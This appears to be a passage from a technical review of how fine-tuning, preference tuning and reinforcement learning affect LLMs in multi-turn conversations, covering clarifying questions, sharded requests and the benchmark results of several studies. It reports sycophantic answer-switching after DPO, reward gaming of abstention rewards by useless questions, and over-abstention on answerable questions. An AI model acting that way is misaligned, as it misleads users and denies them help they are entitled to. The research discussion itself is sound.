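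Chat logs give some indication of how often misunderstandings occur. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used GPT-4o-mini to label messages from WildChat and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for or offered clarification in only 2% of their turns. About 18% of user messages corrected a misunderstanding, and another 5% reworded an earlier request.

Asking few clarifying questions isn't necessarily a fault. In a comparison dataset where a person played the assistant, the assistant also clarified in just 2% of turns, yet users made corrections in only 3% of theirs. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but frequent user corrections are better evidence of a problem than infrequent clarifying questions. Either way, if developers use logged replies as SFT targets, the training data will contain few clarifying questions.

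### How a label on one reply favours a guess

Preference tuning could teach a model to guess even if its data had plenty of turns and incomplete requests. For a conversation history h with two labelled replies, DPO lowers

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(r⁺ | h) / π₀(r⁺ | h)) − log(π(r⁻ | h) / π₀(r⁻ | h)) ] )

where r⁺ is the preferred reply, r⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model in training and π₀ is its frozen starting copy. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting copy. Nothing in the formula refers to later turns, so what happens next can affect training only through the label.

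If annotators judge each reply alone, training in effect pursues a one-reply objective:

maximize the average of s(h, r)

where s is the score for the reply r. A whole-conversation objective also counts what follows:

maximize the average of S(h, r, u₁, r₁, …, uₙ, rₙ) − c · n

Here u₁ to uₙ are the user's later messages, r₁ to rₙ are the model's later replies, S measures how well the finished conversation met the user's need, and c is the penalty for each extra turn. The average is over the different things users might have meant.

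The packing-list request, with invented scores, shows how the two can differ. One reply assumes the user means the US state and gives a full list. The other asks, "Do you mean the country or the US state?" An annotator gives the list 8 out of 10 because it is detailed and ready to use, and gives the question 5 because it contains no list. The reply that guessed therefore gets the preference label.

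Suppose that 60% of users mean the state, a suitable list scores 1, and each extra turn subtracts 0.1. If the model guesses the state, users who meant the country will correct it, but it then produces a suitable list only half the time. If the model asks first, it always produces a suitable list.

guess: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.76

question: 1 − 0.1 = 0.90

Asking leads to the better conversation. But if the model always recovered from a wrong guess, guessing would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 and would be better. With these numbers, asking is better only if the model recovers less than 85% of the time. The models Laban and Hayashi studied often relied on outdated answers, which makes a wrong guess more harmful than it may look to an annotator.

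Instructions to annotators can reduce the bias. Wang and colleagues told their annotators that they could assume the conversation would continue and that a clarifying question was sometimes the best reply. But the same guidelines allowed the top completeness rating only for replies that fully did the task. Annotators were also told to mark a reply down for ignoring an ambiguity only if this made the reply confusing or misleading, and not if it followed a natural reading of the request. A list for the US state follows a natural reading, so it would probably not be marked down.

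Some datasets include judgments that cover more than one reply. *InterMT* (2025), a collection of conversations with text and images, has human preferences for both individual turns and whole conversations.

### What preference tuning does to clarifying questions

The main early evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained Mistral 7B with SFT on UltraChat, then with DPO on UltraFeedback, and saved ten copies during each stage. Each copy wrote the supporter's next message at points in 100 emotional-support conversations between people. The researchers used Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) to measure whether it asked a clarifying question, asked a follow-up question or acknowledged what the other person had said in the same places as the human supporter.

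Agreement showed no trend during SFT but fell as DPO continued. The correlation between DPO steps and agreement was −0.78 for clarifying questions and averaged −0.79 across the three behaviours. The preference data may help explain the decline. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Those percentages include every kind of question, though, even a polite offer of more help at the end of a reply.

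Clarifying questions appeared in 0.47% of the model's replies after SFT and 0.93% after DPO, a difference well within the margin of error, so the results don't show that DPO stopped the model from asking them. Human supporters asked them in 3.05% of their messages. After DPO, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0%, and acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. The evidence is clearer that preference tuning made the model worse at matching when people ask questions. The models were small and from 2023, and UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4.

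Zhang and colleagues suspected that preference labels based on a single reply teach models to assume one meaning of a question, so they labelled clarifying questions by the answers that followed. For each search question, they simulated several users who wanted different answers. The model proposed six clarifying questions, each simulated user replied to them, and the model then answered. They labelled as preferred the clarifying question that led to the right answer for the most users.

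They compared these labels with scores from a reward model trained on 3.8 million one-reply preferences. The figures are F1 scores, which measure how well the model's answers matched the ones the users wanted:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT, always asks first | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO with one-reply scores, always asks first | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
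| DPO with next-turn labels, always asks first | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Next-turn labels beat one-reply scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points. All the DPO models in the table always asked a question, so this gap shows that one-reply scores are worse at choosing between questions. It doesn't show that they favour guesses. Asking also raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. The simulated user knew the answer, so its replies may have contained hints, although the researchers removed replies that stated the answer outright.

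A separate version of the model could ask a clarifying question or answer directly. Ties went to the direct answer to discourage needless questions. Next-turn labels raised the Llama 2 version's F1 score from 21.3 to 24.3. It asked a question in about 56% of cases, but its choices matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. The labels taught it to ask useful questions more than to recognize ambiguous requests.

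Later models still had trouble deciding when to ask questions. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues built a benchmark, RIFTS, from opening messages in WildChat and used it to test seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including the reasoning model o3-mini. The models correctly asked nothing 96% of the time when a message needed no question, but asked the right kind of question only 2% of the time when the benchmark called for a clarifying or follow-up question. The researchers also had a separate model predict which messages needed a question and add an instruction to ask one. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's overall score to 54.5%, compared with 27% for the best unaided model.

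The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as scarce in practice. It also cites Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, a method that teaches models to recognize ambiguity and that outperformed DPO on several conversational tasks. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole dialogues and found that GPT-4.1 came close to the best achievable result, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro. K2-Think V2 often succeeded but received a strongly negative score, partly because it took too many turns. Some models now need to ask less, so adding more questions to the data wouldn't help every model.

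### Users who want an answer at once

An annotator who prefers a full answer over a clarifying question may be right about what users want. One RIFTS message asks for a blog name of at most five characters. Under the benchmark, the correct response is a follow-up question, but many users would rather see a few names and react to them. Some of the replies behind the 98% failure rate on such messages may therefore be reasonable.

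Users also don't always respond when a model prompts them. In Karnam and colleagues' donated histories, ChatGPT suggested a direction for the conversation in about 43% of turns, and users followed fewer than half of these suggestions. Most were probably optional offers rather than necessary questions, but some users would ignore necessary questions too. In the packing-list example, if one user in five left without answering, asking would be worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, slightly less than guessing.

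Rewards can make a model too cautious. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model could either answer a question or decline and explain what was unclear or missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, it handled unanswerable ones best, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply. Adding the penalty restored much of that accuracy.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) penalizes wrong assumptions as well as repeated and irrelevant questions. The penalty for an irrelevant question starts low and grows as the user reveals more. With three details missing at the start and a scaling factor of 2, the penalty is 1/8 of its full value at first and 1/2 once the user has revealed two of the details.

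A model can also answer and check its assumption in the same reply. It could give the packing list for the US state and add, "If you meant the country, tell me and I'll change it." If adding that sentence raised the model's chance of recovering after a wrong guess from 50% to 90%, the reply would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.92, slightly more than asking first. An annotator who saw only that reply might prefer it too.

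## Adding multi-turn conversations to fine-tuning and preference data

Researchers can test whether the shortage of multi-turn examples does any harm by adding conversations to a model's training data. Graf and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 7B.

### The TurnWise test

Their benchmark, TurnWiseEval, puts up to seven related requests before each request from AlpacaEval, a set of single-turn chat requests. For example, a question about famous game-winning plays comes before a request to describe, as a sports commentator, the last seconds of a championship. GPT-4 wrote the replies to the earlier requests, so every tested model continues the same conversation.

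GPT-4.1 then compares the tested model's reply to the last request in the conversation with its reply when given that request alone. The self-comparison score is the percentage of requests for which GPT-4.1 judges the reply from the conversation to be better, so a score of 50 means the conversation caused no loss in quality.

A second measure compares the reply in the conversation with GPT-4's reply to the same request alone, and corrects for length. AlpacaEval makes the same comparison for single requests, so the difference between the two scores also estimates the loss. The two measures disagree for Llama 3.1 8B, which did slightly better against GPT-4 in conversations than on single requests (18.7 against 16.3) but scored only 40.2 in the self-comparison. This is possibly because judge models tend to prefer longer replies and the self-comparison doesn't correct for length, so a model that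 writes more briefly late in a conversation could lose without being less helpful.

Replacing GPT-4's earlier replies with weaker ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the scores of six Olmo models by two points or less. But neither set of replies came from the model being tested, so the test can't measure the harm that a model's own earlier replies do in sharded conversations.

### Stacking independent requests

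Graf and colleagues' data method, TurnWiseData, starts with a real request from the Olmo 3 training data. GPT-4.1 writes one to seven other user messages using only that request, without any replies as input. Some are paraphrases, to imitate a user who is unhappy with an answer and tries again. Others are related questions, to imitate a user exploring a subject. The method puts these messages in sequence, adds replies, and places the original request last.

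If the original request is "Write a short speech for my sister's wedding", the earlier messages might ask about wedding toast etiquette and for good opening lines. Because the original request comes last, a developer can reuse its existing preferred and rejected replies. No message depends on a reply, so the conversation can't drift off its subject.

As an alternative, they tried self-talk, in which a language model plays the user and reacts to each reply. The simulated users changed earlier instructions, asked for an explanation of a reply, or built on something new in it. These conversations more closely resemble the ones in which models get lost, because later messages depend on earlier ones.

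### Results with Olmo 3 7B

All runs started from the same Olmo 3 7B checkpoint, which had already been through SFT. The SFT runs continued training on the added conversations. The preference-tuning runs used DPO on the full Olmo 3 preference mixture, with or without added conversations. "Mixed" data combines stacked requests and self-talk, and "one turn" is the mixed data cut to a single turn. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

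| Training | Self-comparison | Against GPT-4, in conversation | Against GPT-4, single request | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000, one turn | 40.2 | 16.9 | 25.5 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| + 10,000 stacked | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 mixed | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + 20,000 mixed | 42.7 | 22.2 | 24.8 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
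| DPO, no multi-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000, one turn | 38.9 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 83.4 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 stacked | 41.2 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| + 10,000 mixed | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| + 20,000 mixed | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

SFT on 10,000 stacked conversations raised the self-comparison score by 12.8 points but lowered IFEval by 4.6 points and MMLU by 5.3. Preference tuning on 20,000 mixed conversations raised the score by 9.2 points with almost no loss on either benchmark. Every trained version still scored below 50, meaning the judge preferred the model's replies to single requests over its replies in multi-turn conversations. Qwen 3 8B, a model of similar size, scored above 50 without any of this training.

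The one-turn rows weaken the case that the extra turns caused the improvement. One-turn data produced 10.1 of the 11.8 points gained with the full mixed conversations in SFT, and 3.9 of the 5.9 points in preference tuning. Much of the self-comparison gain therefore came from more chat data or from imitating stronger models.

In the comparison with GPT-4, the turns account for more of the improvement. The original SFT model scored 13.9 points lower in conversations than on single requests. The one-turn data reduced this gap to 8.6 points, and the full conversations to 4.9. In preference tuning, the one-turn data widened the gap from 5.4 to 11.5 points because it mainly improved replies to single requests, while 20,000 full conversations narrowed it to 1.3. Each score comes from one run, so differences of a point or two mean little, but models do seem to learn something from full conversations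 that they don't learn from single requests.

The one-turn data lowered IFEval and MMLU about as much as the full conversations did, so the additional turns probably didn't cause those losses. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT is more sensitive to the quality of the model writing the replies because it trains the model to copy them directly. Another possible cause is that the SFT runs lacked a large body of older examples to preserve existing skills, whereas the added data was only a small fraction of the preference mixture. Mixing the conversations into the original SFT data would test this.

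### Choosing how to write the conversations

Stacked requests did slightly better than the mixed data in SFT and about the same in preference tuning. But the test favours stacked requests because it also consists of related, complete requests. The study had no run with self-talk alone. A developer who wants a model to revise its work would still have good reason to keep some self-talk.

Two other methods plan the conversation before writing it. *ConsistentChat* (2025) uses an outline to keep the turns consistent. *Turnslide* (2026) generates conversations in which a model calls tools. It maps which steps can follow which, picks a path through the map, and has a language model write the whole conversation in one call. Models trained on this data reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 63.4% and 53.7% for two methods that averaged 34 and 107 language-model calls per conversation. Simulating every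 turn separately is therefore not always worth the extra calls, at least when a program can define the permitted steps.

Developers still use simulation for open-ended chat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the company Reflection. Reflection took opening messages from WildChat and had a user simulator continue the conversations for up to 32 turns. It cut each conversation at the first reply that repeated an earlier one word for word, or at the first follow-up message that a judge considered unnecessary. These conversations made up 15.1% of the SFT examples, and 24.5% of the tokens, for one of the specialist models that Reflection later combined into Beam.

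### SFT or preference tuning

Olmo 3's preference mixture included 5,000 self-talk conversations and 5,000 with stacked requests. Ettinger and colleagues made the two versions of each conversation differ only in the last reply, so that the label couldn't reflect a mixture of better and worse turns. They kept the lengths of the preferred and rejected replies within 100 tokens of each other to avoid teaching the model to write longer replies.

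Preference tuning did less damage than SFT on single-turn tests, but the way Olmo's developers made the preference pairs left the model more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected. For about half of the pairs, a large model (Qwen3 32B) wrote the preferred reply and a tiny one (Qwen3 0.6B) wrote the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that when a user told Olmo 3 7B that its correct answer was wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before preference tuning and 32% afterwards.

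The researchers traced this to the models that wrote the replies. Qwen3 32B gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. A model trained only on pairs from these two gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred replies produced less than half of the increase. The multi-turn pairs contained no examples of a model giving in, so they were evidently not the cause.

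Graf and colleagues built some of their pairs from the same two models, and their test doesn't include users who are wrong. So a developer who copies the method should also check that the model keeps a correct answer when a user wrongly disputes it. One remedy is to draw replies from many models and let a judge choose between them. Training on only the pairs that Olmo's developers made this way produced less than half the increase.

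Preference pairs from one strong and one weak model may also improve a model less. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), an existing preference dataset raised a small model's average on seven benchmarks by 3.18 points. Five versions of the dataset, each with replies from one strong and one weak model, raised it by 0.55 points on average.

### How many conversations, and which replies to train on

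Doubling the mixed data from 10,000 to 20,000 conversations added 3.3 points to the self-comparison score in preference tuning but only 0.8 in SFT. Raising the turn limit didn't clearly help. In SFT, a limit of two turns gave 43.5 and a limit of eight gave 41.9. In preference tuning, a limit of four turns did best, with 42.9.

More multi-turn data can also fail to help. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn training data for Qwen3 4B under a controlled data budget. The multi-turn data lowered the model's score on multi-turn tool use, while the single-turn data largely preserved it. The paper suggests that the multi-turn training conversations contained errors and matched the benchmark poorly.

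SFT can teach a model to repeat errors in its training conversations. Suppose a model guesses that a user wants metric units, the user objects, and the model then gives the right answer in inches. Training on every reply would teach both the wrong guess and the correction. In conversations where only the last reply can be correct, *DRIFT* (2026) avoids this by training on that reply alone and keeping the earlier ones as context.

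The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes both approaches. The developers trained the version of the model that answers directly on every reply in a conversation. They trained the version that reasons before answering on only the last reply and its reasoning, so they turned each conversation into up to five examples, each ending at a different reply. The choice matters less with stacked requests, because every reply answers a complete request.

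### Selecting better conversations

Instead of writing conversations, a developer can select from existing ones. Li, Zhang and Ye selected 10,000 conversations from Baize, a set of 54,456, in two stages. They converted each user message into a vector representing its meaning, averaged the vectors for each conversation, and sorted the conversations into 1,000 groups. Within each group they repeatedly added the conversation with the highest value of

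0.5 × (similarity to the group's centre) − 0.5 × (highest similarity to one already chosen)

and kept half of the group. This preserves unusual subjects while avoiding near-duplicates. They then dropped conversations whose replies had the wrong form, such as vague advice in answer to a request for steps, and ranked the rest by the entity score described in the previous section.

On the benchmark MT-Eval, a judge gave Llama 3 8B 8.16 out of 10 after training on the selected conversations, compared with 8.00 after training on a random 10,000, 8.09 after training on all of them, and 8.04 with no extra training. Selection made a larger difference on TopDial, which has conversations with a set goal, but only by preventing a decline. The model's score stayed at 7.12 after training on the selected conversations and fell to about 6.6 after training on the random or full data. For Qwen3 8B, even the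 selected data lowered the TopDial score from 7.71 to 7.32.

The selected conversations may also depend little on the order of their turns. When the researchers swapped neighbouring turns, their measure of consistency between turns fell only from 0.599 to 0.596. The measure counts shared names and terms, so it would miss a request such as "make it shorter". Still, the result does not suggest that the method finds many conversations in which a later message changes what the user wants. The method also did not reliably reduce contradictions between replies.

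### Learning from cleaned histories

A more basic limit of TurnWise is that every message in it is a complete request, so its gains don't show that a model can assemble a request from pieces. A model could even score 50 by ignoring the earlier turns and answering only the last message. That would fail in a sharded conversation, where the last message might say only "he loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes".

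In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on sharded conversations and tried to stop it from relying on its own earlier mistakes. Suppose a user asks what a school trip will cost, and the model assumes 30 pupils before the user gives the number. That assumption stays in the conversation and can affect later replies. A copy of the model that reads only the user's messages is not exposed to the assumption.

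MAIGO uses such a copy as a teacher. The model first goes through the conversation and writes its own replies. For one of its earlier replies, the copy reads only the user's messages up to that point and gives its own probabilities for each token of the reply. Training then reduces

loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ d( q(· | user's messages, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), p(· | whole conversation, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

where y₁ to yₙ are the reply's tokens, p is the model, q is the copy, and d measures how far apart their probabilities are. Replies on which the two differ unusually widely count for less. For the final reply, the copy also reads the complete request, but not the correct answer. About one training step in five uses a complete request in a single message, to preserve single-turn skill.

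The results for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with ordinary SFT on the same tasks, were:

| Training | Maths | Function calls | Database queries | Code | SHARDED average | FULL average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 17.8 | 42.2 | 80.6 | 52.8 | 79.3 |
| SFT | 72.1 | 18.2 | 44.1 | 77.7 | 53.0 | 77.5 |
| MAIGO | 82.5 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 85.2 | 66.1 | 78.6 |

Ordinary SFT with the same number of training steps barely changed the SHARDED average. Examples in the right format are apparently not enough, and it also matters what the training rewards at each turn. When Zheng and colleagues trained only on final replies and complete requests, the average was 61.6, so about two thirds of MAIGO's gain didn't depend on correcting the earlier replies.

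They also tested the cause by deleting the untrained model's earlier replies and having it answer again. Accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on function calls and from 60.2% to 78.0% on maths. Code rose from 74.4% to 79.9%, which could be chance with only 164 problems. That rise also conflicts with the drop that Li, Li and colleagues found when they replaced earlier replies in coding conversations. Deleting earlier replies from every conversation may therefore be unwise for long programs. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which SFT starts with only the turns relevant to each reply and later moves to full conversations.

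MAIGO's main results come from training a separate small set of weights for each task and testing it on the same kind of task. A single set trained on all four tasks, with more data, did at least as well, averaging 68.3 on SHARDED. But all four tasks have answers that a program can check, so it isn't clear whether the method would help with an essay or a travel plan. The largest remaining gap is in function calls, where the trained model scores 46.8 when the request arrives in pieces and 82.1 when it arrives in one message.

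## Reinforcement learning over whole conversations

SFT trains a model on examples of good replies, without feedback on what its own replies lead to. RL over whole conversations trains the model on its own replies, rewarding them according to how the conversation turns out. A clarifying question that an annotator would mark down can then receive a higher reward than a guess, because it leads to a better answer two messages later.

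### A conversation as a series of decisions

RL describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. In a conversation, the state is everything said so far, ending with the user's latest message, and the action is the model's next reply. The user's response to that reply produces the next state. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, describe sharded conversations this way. If c_k is the conversation up to the user's kth message and a_k is the model's reply, a conversation of K turns is

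τ = (c₁, a₁, c₂, a₂, …, c_K, a_K)

and training tries to

maximize the average of R(τ)

where R is the reward for the conversation and the average covers all the tasks and all the ways each conversation might go. Often R depends only on the last reply, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

RL needs many thousands of conversations, too many to hold with real people, so developers use a user simulator to write the user's messages. The simulator is usually a language model with a private description of what the user wants. For a sharded task, a program can simply send the next piece of the task. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that the simulator determines which states the model sees. If the simulator always replies politely and clearly, the model gets no practice with users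 who are confused or annoyed.

### Sharing credit among turns

Suppose a user asks how much paint a fence needs but gives its length only in the second message. The model's first reply either asks for the length or assumes one. Its second reply gives a final answer, which earns 1 if it is right. Four training conversations might go like this:

| First reply | Final answer | Reward | Advantage for both replies |
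|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Asks | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Assumes | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Assumes | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

These advantages come from GRPO, the method used in the long-document studies, with the mean reward and standard deviation both equal to 0.5. GRPO reinforces asking once and penalizes it once, and does the same for assuming, so the model doesn't learn from these conversations which is better. In the second conversation, GRPO penalizes a sensible question because of a later arithmetic error.

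Now suppose that the model asks half the time, and that its final answer is right 75% of the time after asking but only 25% of the time after assuming. The average reward is still 0.5. A fairer method credits each reply with the change it makes to the expected reward. For the second conversation:

credit for asking = 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25

credit for the wrong answer = 0 − 0.75 = −0.75

The total is −0.5, the same as the conversation's reward minus the average, but the question now gets positive credit and the slip gets negative credit.

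Given enough conversations, GRPO would also teach the model to favour asking, because asking would have an average advantage of +0.5 and assuming would have −0.5. But the signal is noisy, especially in longer conversations, where more replies affect the result. Assigning credit separately reduces the noise, but it requires estimates of the 75% and the 25%.

### Scoring a reply by the turns that follow

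Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate these values by simulation. After each candidate reply, a user simulator and the model continue the conversation for up to two more turns, and they do this three times. The reply's reward is the average score of the three extended conversations:

score = task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's rating

The first term, the task result, compares the outcome with a reference, such as a target article or the right answer. The second term penalizes long conversations, and the third is a language model's rating of qualities such as how engaging the assistant is. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to be vague at first, make little effort and occasionally make mistakes.

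The researchers generated 500 training conversations for each of three tasks: writing documents, writing code and solving hard maths problems. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the best replies with SFT, or on pairs of better and worse replies with DPO. They then continued with online versions of DPO and of PPO, an older RL method, in which the model being trained took part in the simulations.

| Training | Documents (similarity to target) | Code (pass rate) | Maths (accuracy) | Interactivity on documents |
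|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 |
| None, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but that is relative to low scores. Online DPO beat the prompted model by 1.8 points on documents, 2.0 on code and 4.0 on maths, where 4 points is 8 problems out of 200. Interactivity improved far more, as expected, because the reward includes a judge's rating of it. On documents, simulating future turns gave better results than scoring only the immediate reply with the same three terms.

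CollabLLM also outperformed the untrained model in a trial with 201 participants, who each wrote a document with one of three anonymous assistants over at least eight turns. It raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Of the participants who used it, 56.9% gave their finished document a score of 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

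The model trained on code also asked too many questions in another test. Wu, Galley and colleagues gave it a mix of clear and ambiguous questions about short passages. After training, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but it also asked unnecessarily on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model did get better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

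### Rewarding a model for holding back

Rewarding only right answers gives a model little reason not to guess early. RLAAR, a method from Li, Chen and colleagues, also rewards abstention. In most training conversations, the model receives all the pieces of a problem one at a time and earns a reward of 1 for a right final answer. In 10% of training conversations, the conversation stops while pieces are still missing, and the model earns 1 only if its last reply contains the word "Abstain". The model can't predict when a conversation will stop, so its best policy is to abstain whenever the request is incomplete.

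Long conversations are hard to learn from at first because the model rarely gets them right. RLAAR therefore uses a curriculum that starts with complete problems. It then splits problems into two pieces, and adds another piece each time the model's recent average reward reaches 80% of its initial average on complete problems. After the five-piece stage, the number of pieces varies at random.

The training data came from 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 programming problems, with four conversations per problem in each GRPO group. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

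| Task | CONCAT, before → after | SHARDED, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.4 → 87.2 | 72.8 → 82.2 |
| Code | 60.0 → 63.2 | 35.0 → 44.8 |
| Database queries | 76.0 → 77.6 | 46.1 → 63.2 |
| Function calls | 99.0 → 97.4 | 48.5 → 52.3 |

On average, the SHARDED score rose from 62.6% of the CONCAT score to 75.1%. SFT on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro left it at 62.7%. Performance improved most on database queries, even though the training data contained none, and hardly improved on function calls. The trained model detected missing pieces 73.4% of the time, compared with 33.5% before training and 35.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

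The share of unanswerable conversations has to stay small. Li, Chen and colleagues varied it for Qwen3 1.7B:

| Unanswerable conversations | SHARDED as % of CONCAT | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

Writing "Abstain" is much easier than solving a problem, so if the model can earn the reward that way too often, it stops trying to answer. At 50%, it did far worse on answerable problems than it had with no training.

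The evidence for the curriculum is weaker. The multi-turn ratio was 71.9% with it and 63.2% without it. But when the threshold was lowered from 80% to 60%, the ratio fell to 40.9%. That version spent only 40 steps on the curriculum before switching to the same random mixture that the model without a curriculum used throughout. It's hard to see why a brief curriculum would be so much worse than none, and chance differences between runs may explain part of both results.

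*ICPO* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) also rewards caution, but doesn't train on whole conversations. It uses DeepSeek-V3 to make maths problems unsolvable by removing one or two conditions. For a complete problem, the model being trained gets a reward of 1 for the right answer. For an incomplete one, it gets 1 if DeepSeek-V3 classifies its reply as a clarification, another question, a discussion, a hedge or a refusal, and 0 if it attempts an answer.

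| Model | Untrained | RL on right answers | ICPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.4 | 47.2 | 55.4 |

These accuracies are for maths problems given over several turns. The 75% improvement the paper reports matches the average gain over the untrained models. ICPO scored 6.7 and 8.2 points higher than ordinary RL, but almost the same on single-turn maths. Wang, Mu and colleagues argue that ordinary RL makes models more likely to get lost because it makes them overconfident. Ordinary RL did lead models to attempt more answers to incomplete requests, but their multi-turn accuracy still rose by 9 to 12 points, presumably because they got better at maths.

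A model can game both rewards, because RLAAR checks only for a word and ICPO only for a type of reply. A model could answer every incomplete problem with "Could you tell me more?" and earn the full ICPO reward without working out what was missing. The complete problems discourage it from asking this every time, but the reward doesn't favour useful questions over useless ones. CollabLLM does favour useful questions, because it simulates future turns and a useless question leads to a worse result.

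### Errors that start in earlier replies

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after a bad reply. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how closely the reasoning in a model's final reply followed that in its previous reply. The similarity was usually high, and about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. Models seem to build on their earlier work without checking whether it still holds, which the researchers call contextual inertia.

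GPT-4o also classified the cause of each wrong final answer. It attributed 70% to 90% of these errors to earlier replies that were wrong or had become misleading, and the rest to new mistakes in the last reply. For o3 and GPT-5-mini, the share attributed to earlier replies was again above 70%.

These percentages apply only to problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given the full request at once, which excludes many problems on which it would make new mistakes anyway. GPT-4o judged the causes by reading transcripts, which is weaker evidence than changing a reply and seeing what happens. Li, Li and colleagues replaced replies and also found that earlier ones often do damage. The exact share is still uncertain.

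In one example of how the damage happens, a user wants the cost of physical therapy for two two-hour sessions a week over six weeks, at $125 an hour. Before the user gives the price, the model assumes that insurance will pay 80%. Once it has the price, it correctly calculates 24 × $125 = $3,000, but then applies the insurance coverage it invented and answers $600.

The researchers' remedy, RLSTA, uses the model's own behaviour on complete requests as a guide. First, it collects conversation histories and keeps only those that make the model do worse:

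keep history H if accuracy(full request) > accuracy(H)

This removes problems that the model can't solve anyway and histories that did no harm. The model then writes eight final replies to each remaining history, and each reply y₁ … yₙ earns

reward = correctness + (1/8) × anchor

anchor = [ p(y₁ | full request) × … × p(yₙ | full request, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]^(1/n)

where correctness is 1 or 0 and p comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The anchor is the typical probability that this copy gives each token when it sees the full request and none of the conversation. If a three-token reply has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the anchor is (0.432)^(1/3) ≈ 0.76. The reward is then about 1.09 if the reply is right and 0.09 if it is wrong. The anchor should be lower for a reply that mentions insurance, because nothing in the full request suggests it.

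Chen, Zhang and colleagues built the histories from 800 school maths problems. For the Qwen models, they kept 400 histories in which the information arrived in pieces and 100 in which the user corrected earlier mistakes. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were:

| Training | Maths in pieces | Code in pieces | Maths with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 31.2 | 66.9 |
| SFT | 74.0 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
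| DPO | 63.3 | 31.2 | 52.2 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 80.3 | 33.6 | 83.6 |
| RLSTA | 85.7 | 35.0 | 82.2 |

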